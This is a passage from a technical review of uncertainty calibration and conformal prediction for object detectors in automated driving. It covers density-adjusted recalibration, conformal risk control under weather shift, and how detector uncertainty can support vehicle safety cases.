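4. Subtract the average value on the calibration set and divide by the standard deviation. The result, d, is near 0 for a typical box and negative for an unfamiliar one.

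The density then adjusts the temperature for each box:

T(d) = T × (1 + γ tanh(s × d))

Here s is fitted along with T, and γ limits how much the temperature can change. With γ = 0.2, it can rise or fall by at most 20%. Suppose T = 1.5 and s = −1. A box scored 0.9 gets a corrected score of 0.81 if it is typical (d = 0), 0.77 if it is unfamiliar (d = −2) and 0.86 if it is very familiar (d = 2). A box scored 0.2 rises to 0.28 if typical and 0.32 if unfamiliar. The correction therefore raises low scores most for unfamiliar objects, which worsens calibration if the detector is already overconfident about them.

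For Platt scaling, the method multiplies the scale and the shift by separate density factors. For isotonic regression, it replaces the score with a weighted sum of the score and d, then fits the rising curve to that sum. For example, if the weights are 1 and 0.05, a familiar box (d = 1) and an unfamiliar one (d = −3), both scored 0.7, have sums of 0.75 and 0.55, so they can receive different corrected scores.

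The method scales and shifts the box variances, then multiplies them by a density factor with γ = 0.3 for the camera detector and 0.15 for lidar. The density can therefore change a standard deviation by at most about 16% for the camera detector and 8% for lidar. If errors double in heavy snow, this correction is too small to compensate.

The method fits the weights on d using only clean calibration data, so it assumes that the difference between familiar and slightly unusual boxes in ordinary scenes also indicates how to correct boxes in corrupted scenes.

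### Results on corrupted scenes

Beemelmanns and colleagues trained both detectors on nuScenes, fitted the corrections on 40% of its validation set and tested on the other 60%. For shifted data they used MultiCorrupt, a version of the nuScenes validation set with ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption at three severity levels. Five of these apply to the camera detector and six to the lidar detector. The researchers averaged each error over the ten classes and over twelve score thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. The table gives D-ECE in percent for isotonic regression, fitted either once for all classes or separately for each:

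| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One fit for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| One fit, with density | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Fit per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Fit per class, with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Under corruption, fitting a separate correction for each class removed 43% of the camera detector's calibration error and 69% of the lidar detector's. Adding a density estimate removed another 0.2 percentage points in each case, so an engineer can get most of the benefit from per-class fits alone. The paper states that the calibration of ordinary recalibration methods under corruption is "close to that of the uncalibrated model". This holds for a single fit on the camera detector, which reduced the error only from 13.0% to 12.0%, but not for the per-class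 fits.

The measure favours separate fits for each class because it gives traffic cones the same weight as cars, while the most common classes dominate a single fit. Using density helped much more with a single fit, cutting the lidar error from 15.7% to 10.0%, possibly because a query's density also carries information about its class.

Density also helped with some corruptions and hurt with others. The next table compares isotonic regression per class with and without density:

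| Corruption | Camera, plain | Camera, density | Lidar, plain | Lidar, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Excess brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 | – | – |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Missing beams | – | – | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Missing points | – | – | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | – | 11.0 | 9.3 |

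Adding the density term worsened the calibration of both detectors in fog and motion blur, and of the lidar detector in snow. Almost all of the camera detector's gain came from darkness, and plain isotonic regression would have done better on average without that condition. On this evidence, a manufacturer worried about fog has little reason to add the density term.

The gains also depend on γ. For the lidar detector, the versions of temperature scaling and Platt scaling that use density beat the plain versions at γ = 0.2 but did slightly worse at γ = 0.1. The paper says that the researchers tuned γ on clean data, but also that they chose values that best balanced clean and corrupted results, so the corrupted test data may have influenced the choice.

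Estimating density with normalising flows took 9 ms for 300 queries on an A100, a data-centre processor much faster than a vehicle's computer. A simpler mixture of Gaussians took 0.6 ms, but the camera detector's error under corruption was then 7.43%, almost the same as the 7.45% with plain isotonic regression.

Density made a larger difference to LaECE, which accounts for position. Under corruption, it lowered the camera detector's LaECE from 24.3% to 22.2% and improved it for every corruption. The remaining error is large because many camera boxes lie within 2 metres of an object but not close to its centre. For lidar, the paper reports a fall from 11.1% to 9.3%, but its figures for the six corruptions average 7.9%, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

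Box variances followed a similar pattern. The table gives the miscalibration area of the box centre in percent, with all corrections fitted per class:

| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head, uncorrected | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Variance from distance alone | 2.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
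| Temperature scaling, with density | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The method in the second row ignores the variance head and makes each variance a linear function of the object's distance. For the camera detector, this worked almost as well as temperature scaling on clean data, but it was worse than no correction under corruption, since distance doesn't change when snow falls. For lidar, adding density to this method removed about a quarter of the remaining error under corruption. Heading was the hardest parameter to calibrate. Even with density, its miscalibration area was 6% to 8% on clean data and 8% to 10% under corruption.

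None of the results on corrupted data account for missed objects, so a detector could have a low calibration error there while finding far fewer pedestrians, as in the Cityscapes fog tests.

### From Boston to Singapore

Beemelmanns and colleagues also trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Per-class isotonic regression cut D-ECE from 10.1% to 5.1%, and adding the density term cut it to 3.6%. This is the strongest result for density among the score corrections fitted per class, and the shift is a real change of place instead of a simulated corruption.

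The shift between the two nuScenes cities is milder than many manufacturers would face, because nuScenes used the same sensors and labelling rules in both. When Kuzucu and colleagues tested a 2D detector on images from a different dataset, isotonic regression increased the average error.

The box variances transferred less well. The miscalibration area of the centre was 10.1% without correction, 8.6% with temperature scaling and 8.4% with density. The paper calls this performance robust because geometry changes little between cities, but the detector trained on all of nuScenes had an area of 1.5% on clean data. The difference may be partly because of the smaller training set. Even after correction, a planner in Singapore would have received fairly well-calibrated scores but clearly wrong position ranges.

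## Conformal prediction and the assumption that test data resemble calibration data

Beemelmanns and colleagues moved a camera detector from Boston to Singapore, and even after recalibration it reported position ranges of the wrong size. Recalibration does not guarantee how often a corrected range will contain the true edge. Conformal prediction, which Ries and colleagues used to widen boxes, guarantees a chosen rate regardless of the detector's accuracy or the distribution of its errors. This guarantee depends on the data in use resembling the calibration data, and fog can break that assumption within minutes.

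### A margin from 99 errors

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration examples that played no part in training the network. For the left edge of a box, it has four steps:

1. Run the detector on n labelled examples and record how many pixels the left edge is off in each.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This error is the margin q.
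4. For each new box, report the range from q pixels left of the predicted edge to q pixels right of it.

With 99 errors and an error rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 8 pixels and the detector places a new edge at 300, the range is 292 to 308.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new box comes from the same source as the calibration boxes, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. The range contains the true edge if the new error is among the 90 smallest, which happens with probability 90%. The guarantee also holds for a bad detector, but its large errors make the margin wide.

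Very small calibration sets give no finite margin. With eight calibration errors and a 10% target error rate, the margin would have to be the ninth-smallest error, which does not exist.

A 10% error rate for each edge guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box, because the four edges can fail on different boxes. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate for the box by four, so a 10% rate per box allows 2.5% per edge. The margin is then the 98th smallest of the 99 errors.

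### Controlling the share of missed objects

A missed object has no predicted edges, so this procedure can't account for it. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the failure rate with the average of any loss that lies between 0 and a maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

For missed objects, the loss Lᵢ of image i is the share of its real objects that the detector's boxes fail to match. The system becomes more cautious when the operating threshold τ is lowered, and B is 1 because a detector can at worst miss everything. The rule is to choose the highest threshold that satisfies

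(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added B stands for the new image, whose loss nobody knows yet, so the rule uses the worst case. With 99 images and a miss budget of 20%, the 99 miss fractions may add up to at most 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 19, an average of 19.2%. For example:

| Threshold | Sum of the 99 miss fractions | (Sum + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.0 | 0.280 |
| 0.4 | 21.5 | 0.225 |
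| 0.3 | 18.6 | 0.196 |
| 0.2 | 15.0 | 0.160 |

The rule selects a threshold of 0.3, so the expected miss fraction on a new image is at most 20%. If the losses change smoothly with the threshold, it is also at least α − 2B / (n + 1), or 18%, so the rule is not much more cautious than necessary.

Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the true value lies outside the range and 0 when inside. With 99 examples and a 10% error rate, the inequality allows nine failures, which again gives the 90th smallest error.

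The rule cannot meet a budget of 20% if the detector still misses 25% of objects at the minimum threshold. It also does not account for false positives, so it would select 0.3 in the example whether that threshold produced two false positives per image or a hundred.

### Margins around boxes

De Grancey and colleagues applied split conformal prediction to pedestrian bounding boxes in 2022. According to Ries and colleagues, De Grancey's team compared margins fitted for each edge, each box and each image, and found the first two better suited to locating pedestrians.

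A margin for the whole box can be computed from one number per calibration box. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest margin that makes the predicted box contain the true one. If the true box extends 4 pixels beyond the prediction on the left, 7 on the right and 1 at the bottom, the number is 7. Sorting 99 such numbers gives a margin for the whole box, so the error rate need not be divided equally among the four sides.

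A fixed margin in pixels enlarges small boxes proportionally more than large ones. With 8 pixels added on each side, a distant pedestrian's box grows from 16 to 32 pixels wide, and a nearby car's from 200 to 216. A margin proportional to box size avoids this, and the variance heads described earlier offer another way to scale the margin.

These margins do not cover missed objects, such as a pedestrian the detector draws no box around, because the calibration uses only the errors of detections that match a real object.

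Taylor and colleagues describe a 2023 study of railway signals by Andéol and others, in which the detectors kept all boxes scored above 0.3 and conformal risk control then enlarged them until they covered a set share of the signals in each image. A missed signal counted as a loss unless an enlarged neighbouring box covered it. Enlarging boxes cannot help in an image that has none, and for two of the three pretrained detectors no amount of enlargement kept the loss within the set limit.

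The margins also depended strongly on the loss. For one detector, the measure of box enlargement was 1.56 when the loss was the uncovered area of the signals and 9.83 when boxes had to contain the signals completely. The study did not consider false positives.

### Class sets before boxes

Pedestrians and trucks need different margins around their predicted boxes, but the detector may confuse the two. Timans and colleagues (2024) therefore calibrate the class prediction before the box. Their method first produces a set of classes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, then uses the largest margin that any class in the set requires.

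A common way to build the set is to add classes from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold fitted on the calibration data. If a box has a probability of 0.6 for cyclist and 0.3 for pedestrian, and the threshold is 0.85, the set contains both classes. If cyclists need a margin of 9 pixels, pedestrians 6 and trucks 14, the box gets 9 pixels, the larger margin of the two classes in its set.

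With a 1% error rate for the class and 10% for the box, the joint guarantee is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89%, if the two failures are independent. Ries and colleagues point out that the failures are probably not independent, since distance and occlusion make both class and position harder to predict. They show that the guarantee still holds if the failures tend to occur together.

They also tested the method on KITTI, with margins scaled by the predicted variance:

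| Method | Error rate per edge | Coverage of true boxes | IoU with true boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One margin rule for all classes | 10% | 72% | 80.4% |
| Class sets, then boxes | 10% | 76% | 76.7% |
| Class sets, then boxes | 5% | 88% | 70.2% |

The class sets contained 1.8 classes on average. Ries and colleagues did not run this test on BDD100K, which has uneven class frequencies, or on CODA, which has unusual scenes. They expected larger class sets on both, which would make the boxes too wide. The method would then be least informative on unfamiliar scenes.

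The conformal method of Timans and colleagues covered 88% of true boxes on COCO against a target of 90%, while a deep ensemble covered 21%. Both figures include only objects that the detector found with a score above a fixed threshold, so the guarantee does not apply to missed objects.

### Calibrating the score threshold

Sequential conformal risk control, a 2025 method by Andéol and colleagues, first calibrates the operating threshold, then the box margins and class sets for the boxes that remain. Both steps use the same calibration images, which complicates the proof because the new image has no part in choosing the threshold. Andéol and colleagues therefore compute two thresholds. The vehicle uses the one from the rule above, and the margins are fitted with a slightly higher one, obtained by leaving out the added B. The higher threshold keeps the same boxes or slightly fewer, which makes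 the margins a little more cautious.

This method includes missed objects in the guarantee, but its main threshold losses only count boxes. If an image shows four pedestrians and the detector keeps three boxes on pedestrians and one on a poster, the loss is zero even though the detector missed a pedestrian. The margin step partly corrects for this by pairing every real object with the nearest remaining box and counting a loss if the enlarged box does not cover the object.

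Andéol and colleagues calibrated on 2,500 COCO images and tested on another 2,500. They allowed errors of 2% for the box count, 5% for position and 5% for class. DETR then kept about 19 boxes per image, although COCO images have about seven objects. When the loss was 1 for any image with fewer boxes than objects, DETR kept 26 boxes. The measured errors were close to the allowed levels.

Taylor and colleagues repeated the experiment with YOLOv8x and obtained nearly the same number of boxes, 11.5 per image compared with the published 11.7, but their margins were much smaller. In one configuration, box enlargement was 1.30 instead of 3.87. They traced the difference to the published code, which probably misplaces boxes when it processes several images of different sizes at once. With batches of eight images, the detector's AP fell from 45.1 to 10.7. They confirmed the effect on the margins in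 only one configuration, with 300 calibration and 300 test images.

If this explanation is right, the guarantee held because the margins grew to compensate for the many boxes that were far from their objects. A valid guarantee is therefore not evidence of a good detector. The class sets had the same problem. In three of the four configurations that Taylor and colleagues ran, the sets contained between 38 and 67 classes on average, so a planner would learn almost nothing about an object from them.

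### An average over images and calibration sets

The 90% in the first example is an average over new boxes and over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, but the engineer has only one set. With 99 errors per set, the margin's true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a margin meant to cover 90% of new boxes may cover only 85%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation is about 1 point. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration examples per class, but their driving datasets had fewer for some classes.

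No method can guarantee coverage for every individual scene without further assumptions. With a 20% miss budget, a detector can find everything in four images out of five and nothing in the fifth. Each image has equal weight, so missing the only pedestrian on a street counts as much as missing everyone in a crowd of 20. Andéol and colleagues assign a loss of zero to images without objects. If half the calibration images show empty roads, the detector can miss an average of 40% of the objects per image in the other half and still meet the 20% budget.

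The average miss rate can also hide differences between classes and weather conditions. If 90% of images show clear weather with a miss rate of 17%, and 10% show fog with a miss rate of 47%, the average is 20%. Calibrating each class separately gives a guarantee for each class, but it requires enough examples of the rare classes.

### Exchangeability

Data are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Exchangeable data need not be independent, but every example must have the same distribution. The rank argument relies on exchangeability because the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks only if nothing distinguishes it from the other 99.

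Consecutive video frames violate this condition. At 10 frames per second, 99 frames cover ten seconds of one drive and show mostly the same cars, so a margin fitted to them reflects one street. Randomly splitting the frames into calibration and test sets hides the problem, because almost every test frame then has a near-copy in the calibration set. Taylor and colleagues avoid this by keeping near-duplicate images in the same set in every split.

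Weather also persists from frame to frame. Suppose 5% of the calibration images are foggy. An image picked at random from a year of similar driving has a 5% chance of showing fog, but once a vehicle enters a fog bank, the next five minutes can produce 3,000 foggy frames in a row. The guarantee may hold over the whole year, but the error rate during those five minutes is the error rate in fog.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) tested conformal prediction on classifiers with a coverage target of 80%. They changed the appearance of CIFAR-10 photographs and added noise. Coverage fell to 76%, 52% and 30% as the noise grew stronger. Calibrating on labelled images from the strongest shift restored coverage to 80%, but the prediction sets then contained five of the ten classes on average.

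The loss of coverage is also hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested eight classifiers on supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight had a coverage target of 90% and faced the same shift, but their coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests for dataset shift detected a shift for all eight, but the test results were almost unrelated to how much coverage each classifier lost. A similar monitor in a vehicle might detect fog without indicating whether the coverage guarantee still held.

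### Repairs and what each one needs

**Weighting by likelihood ratio.** Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) weight the calibration examples by the density ratio described earlier, also called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a margin of 8 pixels covers 95% of edges by day and 60% by night, and 90% of the calibration images were taken by day. Without weighting, the margin appears to cover 91.5% of edges. For a vehicle that drives half the time at night, the weighted coverage is 77.5%, so the method chooses a wider margin.

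Weighting calibration examples by the likelihood ratio between test and calibration inputs restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the ratio is known. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, note that an engineer must otherwise estimate the ratio from a sample of the new conditions, which may be scarce. Siahkali and colleagues add that the weights are generally not enough if the objects themselves look different, for example through a new sensor. The relation between images and labels may then also change.

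Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, learn weights for the calibration data from unlabelled images of the new conditions. Their method uses the scores of every possible class to bound the unknown score of the true one. That works for a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but a box edge can lie anywhere, and a missed object has no scores.

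Barber and colleagues (2023) showed that coverage can fall by at most the total-variation distance between the calibration and test data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If 15% of a vehicle's images come from a condition absent from the calibration set and the rest match it, the distance is at most 0.15, so coverage guaranteed at 90% stays at or above 75%. On a journey entirely in the new condition, the distance can reach 1, in which case the bound guarantees no coverage.

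Correia and Louizos call the distance impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions. Barber and colleagues also weight the calibration data, and they fix the weights in advance using prior knowledge of the likely change. A related version of conformal risk control gives less weight to calibration examples that seem unlike the new one. Taylor and colleagues report that, on artificial time series with sudden changes, it cut the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, where the limit was 20%. They describe its weights as heuristics because the distance in its bound is unknown.

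**Updating during use.** Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the working error rate after every prediction:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − failure)

Here "failure" is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.1 percentage points. In the long run, the share of failures settles near the target even if the data change.

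In Lee's experiments, this method recovered the average coverage under severe shift, but the prediction sets became much less informative. It also needs the true label soon after each prediction, which a vehicle on the road does not have. A later, closer view of a car might serve as a substitute, but not for objects that the detector never finds.

If an engineer fits one threshold on foggy images and another on clear ones, the coverage guarantee holds within each condition. This requires labelled images from every condition, and the vehicle must identify which one it is in. When the condition is uncertain, Wang and colleagues use a second classifier to estimate the probability of each condition, and they combine the calibration sets according to those probabilities.

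Suppose the method is applied to a box edge, with 99 calibration errors for clear weather and 99 for fog, and the classifier gives a new image a 70% chance of being clear and a 30% chance of being foggy. A margin of 12 pixels covers 97 of the clear errors and 75 of the foggy ones. The combined coverage is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 90.4%, which meets a 90% target.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the second classifier's probabilities are calibrated in every mixture of conditions the system meets. They tested the method on image classifiers and language models. The method assumes that every new condition is a mixture of the known ones, so the guarantee would not cover a sandstorm if the calibration images showed only rain and fog.

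### Thresholds for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues tested separate calibration on the detector YOLOv8x. They left the model unchanged and used conformal risk control to set its operating threshold, with a 20% limit on the miss rate. DAWN, one of their two datasets, contains 889 usable photographs of traffic in real fog, rain, snow and sand. For each condition, they calibrated on a random half of the images, tested on the other half, and repeated this 200 times.

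With a single threshold for all of DAWN, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the budget in 98% of the splits. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image. These miss rates are within the range of roughly 18% to 20% that the theory predicts for calibration halves of about 90 to 130 images.

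Night driving, tested on BDD100K, was much harder. The threshold for clear days did not meet the budget at night, and thresholds fitted on night images met it only with 43 to 117 false positives per image.

Objects that the detector cannot find at any threshold help explain this drawback. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a minimum score of 0.001. If a detector never finds 15% of objects and may miss at most 20%, it can miss only another 5%. It must therefore keep 80 of every 85 objects it can find, including those whose boxes score barely above the background.

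The method requires identifying the weather while the vehicle is driving, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably separate fog from other conditions. Even with the weather known, the guarantee requires images within each condition to be exchangeable, so grouping light mist and dense fog under one label would recreate the mismatch between calibration and test data on a smaller scale.

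Because the miss budget determines the number of false positives, Taylor and colleagues propose setting the trade-off between misses and false positives directly, with the λ rule described earlier. They estimate the probability that each box is real from the detector's own outputs. When they fixed this trade-off, separate thresholds for each kind of weather gave no gain over a single threshold, and the total cost was 0.98 to 1.03 times as high.

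The proposed probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points on BDD100K, but they were too low in DAWN's fog. Boxes there with probabilities near the 9.1% cut-off were real 17% of the time, so the rule discards boxes that the chosen trade-off would keep. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guarantee on missed objects for each condition by applying conformal risk control to the trade-off. They have not yet tested this, and much of the evaluation described in the preprint has yet to be done.

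## Whether a safety case can rely on a detector's uncertainty

Conformal risk control can keep a detector's average miss rate at or below 20%, but a manufacturer has to show that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. The manufacturer argues this in a safety case, which breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Uncertainty estimates could support several of the smaller claims, and each use requires the estimate to have a different property.

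### Four uses with different requirements

The most direct use of a detector's uncertainty in a safety case is as a run-time monitor. If the detector reliably indicated when its output was doubtful, the vehicle could give more weight to another sensor, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand control to the driver (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*). For this to work, wrong outputs must get higher uncertainties than correct ones, and the alarm threshold must keep working when conditions change. The uncertainties do not have to be calibrated probabilities.

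Tracking and planning software uses the numerical values of a detector's uncertainty estimates, so their size matters. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe an emergency braking system that assigns confidence levels to the positions and motion of nearby objects before it chooses an action. Suppose a planner adds a margin around each obstacle so that the true position falls inside it both lengthwise and sideways 95% of the time. If the predicted standard deviations are half the correct size and the two directions are equally uncertain, the margin contains the true position only 54% of the time.

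In a third use, the manufacturer cites the detector's failure rate as evidence. The safety case then needs an upper bound on how often the detector fails in the operating domain, and the bound must account for the limited size of the test. The scores of individual boxes matter less than the test data, which must represent the roads and weather the vehicle will encounter.

The least demanding use of a detector's uncertainty is to find gaps in its training data. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat a pedestrian detection with low confidence as a sign of a weakness that engineers should diagnose and address, for example by adding training images. A rough ranking of images by uncertainty is enough, because a poor choice wastes only the cost of labelling an image. However, the ranking will not reveal objects that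 the detector misses or gets wrong with high confidence.

### A monitor that catches 90% of errors

An example with invented figures shows how much a safety case can gain from a monitor. A detector errs once in 1,000 cases, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors in time for the vehicle to respond safely. One error in 10,000 cases remains. The table shows how that changes under other assumptions:

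| Situation | Errors per 10,000 cases | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 10 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fog weakens only the monitor | 10 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fog also makes the detector err five times as often | 50 | 50% | 1 in 400 |
| Clear weather, but six in ten errors are missed objects without a box | 10 | 36% | 1 in 1,560 |

In the last row, the monitor uses only the scores of the output boxes. It catches 90% of the errors that have a box, but it can't flag an object for which the detector returned nothing. To detect a missed pedestrian, the vehicle needs other information, such as a radar return where the camera shows no object. Willers and colleagues point out that people do not vanish within a few milliseconds, so a tracker can also help if the detector found the pedestrian in earlier frames.

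The 90% figure itself needs evidence, which is hard to collect because a good detector makes few errors. If the detector makes one error in 1,000 cases, a test on 30,000 independent labelled cases will contain about 30 errors. If the monitor catches 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 73% to 98%. At the lower end, the remaining error rate would be almost three times the claimed rate.

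False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it flags 1% of correct frames at 10 frames per second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking at the wrong moment might cause severe harm, and that the system has to act faster than a human could take over.

### From detector errors to crashes

An error rate per frame is a poor measure of crash risk, because many errors are harmless. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that earlier safety cases for perception left out the step linking detector errors to crashes. One template included sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector correctly handles 87% of images with traffic lights, but it did not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

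The ISCaP safety case template connects perception errors to crashes through hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a vehicle waiting to turn left may fail to detect an oncoming car over several frames and begin its turn. The template multiplies how often the scenario occurs, how often the error pattern occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. It then splits the error pattern's rate by conditions that affect perception, such as weather. Test results are used only at the lowest level of this breakdown, and the levels above are calculated. The result assumes that all other parts of the vehicle work as designed.

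Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, filled in this template for a stopped car ahead, using the detector YOLOv5x6 and images from BDD100K. They grouped the training images by conditions such as weather, time of day and brightness, and excluded two groups in which the detector was unreliable. For the remaining conditions they calculated:

- The detector misses an object in at most 23% of frames.
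- The vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and 10 frames per second, that is 0.22% of frames.
- Every miss of a stopped car leads to a crash.

The product is 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about one crash every 2 kilometres. Salvi and colleagues call the third assumption conservative and leave a human expert to judge the result, but this bound is too loose to support a claim of safety.

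The bound is loose mostly because it counts a single missed frame as a crash. In the scenario, the tracker loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash takes five more. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be roughly one in a billion. But a car that is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the true rate depends on how misses cluster in time, which a test on separate images cannot measure.

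The same study compared several run-time monitors, which predicted errors from the weather, the scene and image properties such as blur, without using the detector's confidence scores. The table covers hazardous misses, meaning a missed car in the region directly ahead. The share caught follows from the published safety gain and residual hazard:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm |
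|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules (Salvi and colleagues) | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that raises alarms at random catches errors at about the same rate as it interrupts normal driving. None of the trained monitors did much better than that, and the decision tree did worse. The fuzzy monitor caught no hazardous misses, although the paper's abstract claims that it increased safety more than its competitors while keeping the detector available. The other monitors caught some, with many false alarms, even though Salvi and colleagues argue that little room for improvement remained once they had excluded the unreliable conditions. Working back from the published rates gives only about 13 hazardous misses, so the test was too small to rank the monitors reliably.

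### Arguments for giving credit

Supporters of run-time uncertainty do not claim that it makes a detector safe on its own. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety envelope, a supervisor that monitors the neural network and switches to a verified fallback when it detects a problem. The paper proposes measuring, at each confidence threshold, the share of all inputs that give certain but wrong outputs, which should be as low as possible, and the share that give certain and correct outputs, which should be as high as possible.

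Henne and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and none of their tests involved dataset shift. On CIFAR-10, a confidence threshold could lower the share of certain but wrong outputs from almost 12% to 2%, while 75% of outputs remained certain and correct. The other 23% would have gone to the fallback. About 10 points of that were errors, roughly five in six of all errors, and about 13 points were correct answers. Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. The scores of an ordinary small network were better than expected on German traffic signs, but those of a deeper network were less useful for filtering out errors on CIFAR-10.

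Uncertainty wrappers, which Kläs and Sembach proposed in 2019, estimate uncertainty outside the network. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that a wrapper separates errors that come from the limits of the model, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope. A decision tree groups inputs by factors that affect their quality, such as rain and darkness. For each group, the wrapper uses test results to calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a stated confidence level.

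Suppose the wrapper's branch for dry daylight has 3,000 test cases without an error, and its branch for heavy rain at night has 60, also without an error. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then 0.1% for the first branch and about 5% for the second. An ordinary confidence score might be equally high in both, but the wrapper's bound is 50 times higher in the rain because that branch has fewer test cases. A safety case can use such a bound directly, provided the test cases represent the conditions each branch covers.

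The estimate for scope is harder to justify. If the wrapper estimates a 2% chance that the vehicle has left its intended conditions, and the engineer cautiously treats every output there as wrong, the bound in dry daylight rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. Nearly all of that bound comes from the scope estimate. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes how its researchers built calibration data for such an estimate by corrupting traffic-sign images. They applied one effect, such as blur, to the first 75% and another, such as fog, to the last 75%, so half of the images had both. Calibration on two artificial effects gives little assurance about a third, such as a dirty lens.

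Applying a wrapper to a detector also requires deciding what counts as an error. A bound on the error rate per output box does not cover missed objects, and neither does a monitor based on box scores. An engineer could instead bound the share of frames in which the detector misses a relevant object, but this requires complete labels for the test frames.

Conformal methods offer a similar kind of bound, and *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) extends it from single predictions to a whole navigation task. The framework quantifies the uncertainty of a pretrained perception model so that a robot's planner can give a statistical assurance of safety. Once the planner reacts to the detector, the robot takes different paths and sees different views from those in the calibration data. The framework accounts for this shift, which ordinary calibration does not. In simulation and on hardware, it was considerably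 safer than baselines without this correction. Its assurance covers new obstacle shapes and layouts but assumes that obstacles do not move, so it does not apply to most traffic.

On the road, a conformal guarantee would hold only in conditions that the calibration data represent, so the vehicle would also have to detect when it leaves those conditions. The weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not do this reliably for fog.

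### Why the estimate may fail when the vehicle needs it

Willers and colleagues, who work on automated driving at Bosch, include unreliable confidence in their list of nine safety concerns about deep learning. They cite the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured, and evidence that networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, can give arbitrarily high probabilities far from their training data. Ulmer and Cinà later offered a theoretical explanation, in *Know Your Limits*, of why a large family of uncertainty estimates for ReLU classifiers does not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

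Willers and colleagues call confidence information "a vital enabler of a safety argument" and recommend using it to address five of their nine concerns, including change over time and rare critical situations. A weakness in the confidence scores would therefore undermine several parts of the safety case. They consider it an open question how to tell whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for driving, since the usual measures of calibration error depend heavily on the number of bins.

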